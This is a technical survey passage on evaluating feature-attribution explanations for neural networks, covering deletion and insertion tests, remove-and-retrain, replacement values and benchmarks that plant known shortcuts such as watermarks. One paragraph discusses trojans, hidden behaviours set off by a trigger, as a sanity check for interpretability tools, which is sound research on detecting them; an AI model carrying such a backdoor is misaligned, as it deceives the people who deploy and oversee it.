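Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the usual versions of these tests in *RISE*. They wanted a test that doesn't need people to outline objects in the images, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, which an outline of the car would leave out.

The deletion test treats one image as follows.

1. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted category.
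2. Rank the pixels by their scores in the explanation.
3. Set the highest-ranked batch of pixels to a constant, such as zero.
4. Run the model again and record the new probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch until no original pixels remain.
6. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

With n batches and recorded probabilities h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, the area is

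AUC = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)/2, summed from i = 1 to n.

It lies between 0 and 1, and a low area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Suppose that two explanations of the same output give these curves:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Explanation B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

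For A, the averages of neighbouring points are 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.325. A wins.

The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of rank, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant in the deletion test but started the insertion test from a blurred image. Restoring an oval region on a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the network may classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids such edges, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. They didn't use it for deletion because blurring a small region removes too little, since a good network can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. The choice of replacement value, which is whatever a test puts in place of a removed input, was therefore a matter of judgement from the start.

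The same paper introduced an explanation method, also called RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and gives most credit to the pixels that were visible when the output was high. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. On insertion it scored 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE has a natural advantage on the deletion test, because both measure how the network reacts when parts of the image are set to zero.

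According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do better on the deletion test and spread-out maps on the insertion test. Researchers also stop the tests at different points, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

### Removing and retraining

An image with many pixels removed is out of distribution. The model may fail on it because the training images had no such holes, even if the missing pixels did not matter.

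In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet test image with the average colour, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and most of the original drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar.

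Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute an explanation for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues used shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They did this five times for each setting.
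4. Compare the result with that of networks trained after random removal.

A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random ranking does. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets. The table shows some of their ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed.

| What chose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
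| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Guided Backprop is a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, squares the results and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead.

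The three basic methods did worse than chance, which caused some alarm because they are widely used. They did badly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as the least important. In the microphone example, that rule would rank the fan microphone last, although the model depends on both microphones equally. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than chance.

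#### The shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measures a side effect of retraining, which is that the new network can learn from where the inputs were removed. Suppose a model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, which the experimenter then removes. The new network can learn to look for the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

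In real photographs too, the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the removal masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an explanation would remove. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

They made the removed pixels harder to detect by estimating each one from its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. They then ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, meaning they did not agree. With the neighbour fill, it rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference, as rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94. Skipping retraining cut the time for one method from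 3,903 seconds to 33.

Integrated Gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy copies without squaring, ranked last of four Integrated Gradients variants under the constant fill when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. Under the neighbour fill it ranked first, ahead of the squared and variance versions. Hooker and colleagues had found ordinary SmoothGrad no better than chance. They used other image collections, so the results don't strictly conflict, but leakage may explain part of SmoothGrad's poor result in their test. It can't explain the 11% accuracy of SmoothGrad-Squared, because leakage raises accuracy.

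### When one input is a copy of another

Correlated inputs cause a problem that no choice of replacement value can fix. Suppose the target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs x1 and x2 both equal z, and x3 is an unrelated coin toss. A model predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of its output, and guesses if the output is zero. The test replaces a removed input with its average, which is zero.

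| Inputs removed | Original model uses only x1 | Original model averages x1 and x2 | Any model, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, an explanation that correctly ranks x1 first gets the same result at the first step as one that wrongly ranks x3 first, because the retrained model switches to x2. Accuracy falls only when both copies are gone, so an unchanged score can't distinguish a wrong ranking from a redundant input. The middle column shows that skipping the retraining doesn't always help, since a model that averages the copies can stay accurate with either one.

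Many pixels in photographs are near-copies of their neighbors. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels on CIFAR-10. Hooker and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as the removed share grows. That works if the ranking eventually reaches all the copies, but a faithful explanation of a model that uses only x1 need not rank x2 above x3.

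#### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with a film review that calls the movie great and says the reviewer really liked it. Either phrase alone shows that the review is positive. If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation will highlight that word, but a model retrained without it can use the other phrase.

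Their fix, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the explanations after every round of retraining and keeps the earlier removals in place. In the example with copies, the first round removes x1. The retrained model depends on x2, so a faithful method ranks x2 first. The second round then removes x2, and accuracy drops to 50%. A method that keeps choosing irrelevant inputs will not produce this drop.

Madsen and colleagues tested four ways of scoring words on eight text datasets, with two types of network and five training runs for each setting. They scored each method by the area between its curve and the curve for random removal, divided by the largest area possible. On a set of diabetes records with more than 2,000 words each, the plain gradient counted as faithful only under the recursive version of the test. No method was best throughout, and the results depended on both the task and the network.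 Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computing as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computing.

The procedure takes a lot of computation, and Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP, which would have to explain every example again in every round. To save time, they removed 10% of the words in each round, so a batch could leave some redundant words behind. Removing one word at a time changed the numbers but not their conclusions.

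#### A different model

The retrained network has the same design as the original but different weights. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This argument is reasonable, but it helps little when accuracy does not fall.

Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, four of which carry information about the target, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in the order of a deliberately bad ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until only the four informative inputs were left. They take this as proof that a test without retraining is misleading.

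But all 16 inputs in that dataset share a common noise term, so the 12 uninformative inputs are suppressors. A linear model fitted by least squares will generally use them, so removing them lowered the original model's accuracy. The retrained model didn't need them, because the four informative inputs can cancel the noise among themselves. The ranking was still poor, but the fall in accuracy reflected the original model's use of the removed inputs.

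In recursive ROAR, the explanations after the first round describe new models, so the final curve scores a method across a series of models. A researcher choosing a method may want that score, but it is indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to trust one explanation of one deployed model.

### Fine-tuning on random removals

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) seek a compromise by training the model to handle missing inputs while changing it as little as possible.

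1. Copy the model and train the copy a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share β of the whole.
2. Take the s inputs that the explanation ranks highest and remove a random part of them, never more than a share β of all the inputs.
3. Repeat this with several random draws and record the average loss of accuracy. A large loss is good.
4. Do the same with the low-ranked inputs, where a small loss is good.

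If d is the total number of inputs and α₀ is the share of the top group that the experimenter would like to remove, the share actually removed is

α = min(α₀, βd/s).

For example, suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, with β = 0.1, s = 400 and α₀ = 0.5. Half of the top group would be 200 pixels, but the cap is 100, so α is 0.25. The cap keeps the test images similar to those in the extra training. Because the training masks are random, the copy can't learn to infer the category from the shape of the removed area. The same copy works for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

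Evaluating a test requires explanations whose order of quality is known. Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise, from 0% to 100% in six steps. A sound test should rank the cleaner versions above the noisier ones. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order when they removed the top-ranked pixels from photographs. Signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part but does no fine-tuning.

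| Explanation and images | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row is worrying because ROAR ranked the noisier explanation higher almost every time, and even F-Fidelity only partly recovered the correct order. In three of the four rows, R-Fidelity did just as well as F-Fidelity, so much of the gain seems to come from removing less at once. On two text datasets, plain removal did about as well as any other test. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language networks coping better with missing words, and recommend the simpler test for models that are robust in this way.

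Random damage is easy to detect, though. Real methods differ systematically, for instance in how they share credit between correlated inputs, and this experiment doesn't show that F-Fidelity can rank them correctly. Fine-tuning also doesn't solve the problem of copies, and may make it worse, because a model trained with random inputs missing is likely to learn to use x2 whenever x1 is gone.

### The replacement value

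A linear model is enough to show how much a test's result depends on the value that replaces a removed input. Suppose the output is 3x1 + x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 5, so the output is 11. Across the dataset, x1 averages 1.5 and x2 averages 1.

| Replacement value | Output after replacing x1 | Output after replacing x2 | Input that should rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 6 | x1 |
| Dataset average | 9.5 | 7 | x2 |

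A method that ranks x1 first wins under one fill and loses under the other, even though both rows use the same model and data.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) generalize this argument in *Back to the Baseline*. They prove that for linear models with zero as the fill, any method that ranks inputs by weight times value gets the best deletion score, as Integrated Gradients and RISE both do. They also claim that if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input instead of replacing it, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank by weight alone. The proof of this second claim has a sign error. In the example, adding noise that averages ½ raises the output to 12.5 for x1 and to 11.5 for x2, so the lowest curve comes from starting with the smallest weight, the reverse of the gradient's order. Their broader point still holds, because the winning order changes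 with the fill.

Picard and colleagues applied 11 replacement values to more than 15 explanation methods on ImageNet. The values included zero, a random colour, the average colour of the image or of the whole dataset, two kinds of noise, and pixels shuffled locally or across the image. They point out that the ranking of the methods under deletion changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement value. They found the same instability in a second type of network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others.

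The insertion ranking was much steadier, but for a poor reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still far from the network's training data, so a method scored well if it quickly made the image look normal again, whatever the fill. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images.

Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off. The fills that erased the most information produced the strangest images, and the gentler ones left some information behind. Filling the gap with an image generator can fail badly. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it and the test removes the snow, the generator will paint in more snow. They propose searching for a fill image that makes the network's last layer receive only zeros. This fill erased more information while staying closer to familiar images, but each network needs its own.

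#### A clinical example

How inputs are removed can affect results on medical scans. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify breast magnetic resonance scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran the deletion test on 116 of them. They used three constant fills and attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch and so needs no replacement value. Lower scores are better.

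| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps more spatial detail, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the network's attention weights. With the black fill, which lay well outside the range of real scans, no method appeared to beat a random order. With attention masking, all three clearly did. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the two leading methods change order between fills, but the gaps between those two are well within the margins of error, so the difference from random is the more reliable finding.

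Poolpol and colleagues also point out that the comparison is unfair because some maps explain one category, while others, such as raw attention, are the same for every category. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three categories, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of its lead had come from its maps being specific to the category the test tracked.

The network was right on only 57% of the scans. That doesn't invalidate the test, since an inaccurate network's outputs also depend on its inputs, but the ranking may be different for a more accurate one.

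### Noisy, correlated data with many inputs

A removal test tries very few of the possible combinations of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Even if the experimenter removes them one at a time, the test covers only 50,177 of the 2^50,176 possible sets of pixels, and each set contains the next. If a pixel matters only when some other pixel is missing, the test may miss its effect.

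If removing the top-ranked inputs causes a much larger fall than removing random ones, and does so for several replacement values, that is good evidence that the model depends on the top-ranked inputs. Noise doesn't undermine this conclusion, because a suppressor that the model uses should count as an input it depends on. A small fall is much harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, as the example with copies shows.

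Methods that score about the same on these tests can still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to networks that plan delivery routes. Altering only the location that a method ranked highest changed the network's decision about half of the time. This rate differed by no more than 0.02 between methods, but the methods highlighted different kinds of input.

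The standard tests (deletion, insertion and ROAR) also ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the inputs. In the earlier two-input example, marginal Shapley values split the credit 1 to 0 and conditional values split it 0.55 to 0.45. Both put the same input first, so they get identical results on all three tests. Some newer tests for language models use the size of the scores by removing more of a word the higher its score, but they then remove different amounts of information for methods that spread their scores differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

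## Tests that add a known signal to real data

When removing an input barely changes the output, a removal test can't show whether the explanation was wrong or the model used another input instead. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by adding a known pattern to real data and training a model that has to use it, so that they know part of what a correct explanation should contain. Statisticians call such data a plasmode, which *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes as real data that keep their structure but contain a truth chosen by the experimenter.

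The added signal usually imitates a shortcut, such as a hospital label that a model uses instead of signs of the disease. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss shortcuts because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the test data often contain the same accidental pattern as the training data.

### Making the model depend on the signal

A model may ignore an added pattern, so the test must also confirm that the model uses it. In one earlier benchmark, every photograph of a dog or a bird had a background that matched its category, and the background counted as the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model could reach high accuracy from the background alone or from the animal alone. An explanation that highlighted the animal might therefore have been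 correct.

Their own procedure removes the alternative. For a task with two categories, it works as follows.

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. The original content of the images then allows an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses, and the original content is useless.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image that is now positive.
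3. Record every place where any version of the alteration could appear. Zhou and colleagues call this the joint effective region.
4. Train a model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on new images. If the accuracy is clearly above the limit in step 1, the model must be using the alteration.
5. Run the explanation method and calculate the share of the total score that falls inside the region.

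With sᵢ as the score of pixel i, the share is

Attr% = Σ|sᵢ| inside the region ÷ Σ|sᵢ| over the whole image.

If the region covers 10% of the image, a map that spreads its scores evenly gets 10%. When r is 0.5 and the model is nearly perfect, a correct map should get close to 100%.

Step 3 matters because a model can use the absence of a pattern. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. The model might classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. A faithful explanation would then highlight the top edge, although nobody altered any pixels there.

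A model that ignores the alteration has a negligible chance of reaching a high accuracy in step 4 by luck. If the limit is 50%, its probability of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

#### Results on images and text

Zhou and colleagues downloaded 1,200 photographs of each bird species and trained 100 networks, each on two similar species with randomly assigned labels. They used five alterations: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, and a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers used these to compare the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

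No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. The methods were often better at highlighting a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative answer. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark to measure its effect, but it can't easily add one where it's missing.

As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the share of credit an explanation gives to the alteration should rise too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, which is a drawback because people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

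In their text experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the networks had to be using the articles to reach their accuracy of over 97%. Attention weights set how much each position in a text contributes to a network's summary of the whole, and some people read them as an explanation. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it calculates attention, so the weight on a word also reflects its neighbours.

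Rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the text using only those, did much better on the same reviews. But when the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label, one of the two models tested often selected those too.

### How real the task remains

At r = 0.5 the birds no longer matter, and the network only has to detect whether a photograph has, say, a watermark. The inputs still have the noise, correlations and large number of pixels of real photographs, but the task is artificial. Zhou and colleagues describe their experiments as unit tests on "semi-natural" data.

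A larger r makes the birds useful again but weakens the reference. To calculate how much credit the alteration should then get, Zhou and colleagues treat the altered region and the rest of the image as two players in the Shapley rule, with accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with neither part, 1 with the altered region alone or with both parts, and some value a, at most r, with the rest alone. The altered region's Shapley value is ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)], and the value for the rest is ½[(a − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]. These sum to 0.5, so the altered region's share of the credit is 1.5 − a, which is at least 1.5 − r.

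| r | Highest accuracy from the bird alone | Lowest acceptable share for the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

SHAP on watermarks followed the expected decline as r rose, while most other combinations did not. But the last row shows a problem with the formula for the expected values. At r = 1, a network could ignore the watermark and classify the birds perfectly, yet the formula would still assign the watermark half of the credit, because it measures how well the watermark predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive. The expected values are reliable only near r = 0.5, where the task is least realistic.

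Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, preserve more of the original task. They keep a text dataset's original labels and add 20% more examples, which are copies of existing texts with made-up words inserted. The inserted words determine each copy's label, so the model has to learn both the original task and the shortcut. The shortcut can be a single word, a word that counts only when another is present, or the order of two words.

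To confirm that a model uses the inserted words, researchers test it on data in which those words determine every label. The model should be almost perfect, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. The models with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts. Some of the most popular versions of common explanation methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simple worked very well on the language model BERT.

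Sarpong and Commey value this design because words that people mark as evidence can't show what a model relies on. But the design provides a reference only for texts with inserted words, so it doesn't check explanations of ordinary film reviews.

Some benchmarks use less realistic data to get a more complete reference. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books so that, unlike in many ordinary photographs, the background can't be used to predict the category.

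Added signals may also be easier to find than natural ones. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and according to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), models tend to learn the link between trigger and output especially strongly. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) acknowledges that many real faults are unlike trojans and describes finding trojans as a basic sanity check. Even so, crowdworkers in the benchmark behind that competition picked the right trigger from eight options only 49% of the time. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method will find natural faults. The same caution applies to tests that implant behaviours in language models.

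### Known and unknown signals

Zhou and colleagues knew which region to examine, but an engineer who inherits a trained model usually doesn't know whether it has a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a pattern that appears with a category in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

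The researchers used X-rays of knees with arthritis, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of children's hands, from which the model estimates the child's stage of development. They added a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one category, such as the hands of children before puberty.

A "spurious score" measures how much a model depends on the signal. To compute it, researchers add the signal to images that the model puts in other categories, and count how many the model then moves to the category that the signal accompanied in training. If 90 out of 100 move, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every category.

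They then compare heat maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. This comparison gives three main measures.

- **Known signal:** compare the spurious model's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern:** compare the two models' maps of images without the signal. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert the engineer.
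- **False alarm:** compare the two models' maps of images with the signal. High similarity is bad, because the map of the normal model would suggest a fault that it doesn't have.

The table shows the results for the hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
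| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but none reliably showed the blur. A highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model relied on the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal tag-only map when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it did not.

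The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. By Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the two models' maps did look different for three of the four methods. They still conclude from these results that the methods can't reveal an unknown signal. They don't compare two normal models trained from different random starting points. If those models' maps differed just as much, an engineer would learn nothing from the difference between the original two models' maps.

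#### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, results from TCAV, the training examples with the most influence on an output, or only the model's outputs. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

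| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible signals and had TCAV results tended to reject the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the signal is slightly too strong. Among people who had not been told about possible signals, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model at 4, so they did make people more cautious about the spurious model. But a rating of 3 means undecided, which might not stop anyone from deploying the model.

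TCAV requires the user to think of the tag before testing for it. Adebayo and colleagues also examined a variant that finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

Heat maps can highlight only what is in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model that had learned to rely on an added patch often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heat map of such a sheep can't show the missing patch, so the researchers traced the error to pixels in the training images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that unknown shortcuts may vary from image to image, which makes inspecting a few maps even less reliable.

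### A classifier in place of the user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures have no clear zero point. In a check with artificial heat maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, and pure noise scored 0.965.

The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The test used 100 models of each type for each signal. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested on explanations of new images from the other 30. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means that the explanations did not help it tell the two types apart. Because the score is always an accuracy, it can compare heat maps with methods that return training examples or concepts.

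The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The heat maps came from Integrated Gradients.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
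| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

"Unrelated" images contain no signal and belong to a category that never appeared with the signal. A person sees nothing suspicious in their maps, yet on 3dshapes the classifier was almost always right. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a good deal of information about unknown shortcuts, in a form that people can't see.

This is a weak reply on the question of unknown signals, because the classifier was trained on correctly labelled explanations of 70 models with exactly the same signal it was tested on. An engineer with one suspect model has no such training data. A fairer test would train the classifier on explanations of models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognised models that rely on noise.

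The high accuracy on unrelated images could also mean that training on altered images leaves traces throughout a network, including in parts that have nothing to do with the shortcut. A classifier could recognise those traces in a heat map even if the map doesn't show what the model relies on. The results come from simple generated shapes, so they may not hold for photographs or X-rays. Still, Cardozo and colleagues establish that people's failure to spot a shortcut doesn't prove that the explanation contains no trace of it.

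### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A heat map may highlight a shortcut because the pattern stands out, whether or not the model uses it. The success of an edge detector in *XAI-TRIS* had already raised this possibility, and Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Feature salience*. They started from a well-known 2019 result, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used a heat map to show that a model recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

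Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to prepare three versions of a dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the images in each category have it. In the third, no image has it. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the data and five random starting points.

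They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the first row had learned to rely on the watermark.

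Each network then received the same test images with and without the watermark. Clark and colleagues explained the outputs with five methods: Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients; Deconvolution, which passes positive signals back through the network; and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. For comparison, they applied the same kind of edge filter as in *XAI-TRIS*.

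Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark, or RIW:

RIW = average absolute score per watermark pixel ÷ average absolute score per pixel in the whole image.

A value of 2 means watermark pixels received twice the average. The table gives the mean values for cat images with the watermark in a fixed position.

| Training data | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | Deconvolution | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
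|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.38 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 2.38 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks that had not been trained on watermarked images. If the maps mainly reflected a learned shortcut, the first row should be far higher than the others. The edge filter, which uses no information from any network, scored 1.79. On the same images without the watermark, all the values were between 0.99 and 1.24.

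Clark and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training accounted for only 2% or 3%, but the difference between balanced training and training without watermarks accounted for up to 33%, so a watermark's unfamiliarity seems to attract attribution too.

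#### Colour and brightness

A watermark both adds sharp edges and brightens the image. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were otherwise the same, and the networks performed just as well. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more, as did Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

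The reversal makes sense for Integrated Gradients because its scores depend on each pixel's distance from the starting point, which is zero here. A bright pixel is far from zero under the usual encoding and close to it under the reversed one. An arbitrary choice of encoding therefore changes the explanation, even though both encodings contain the same information.

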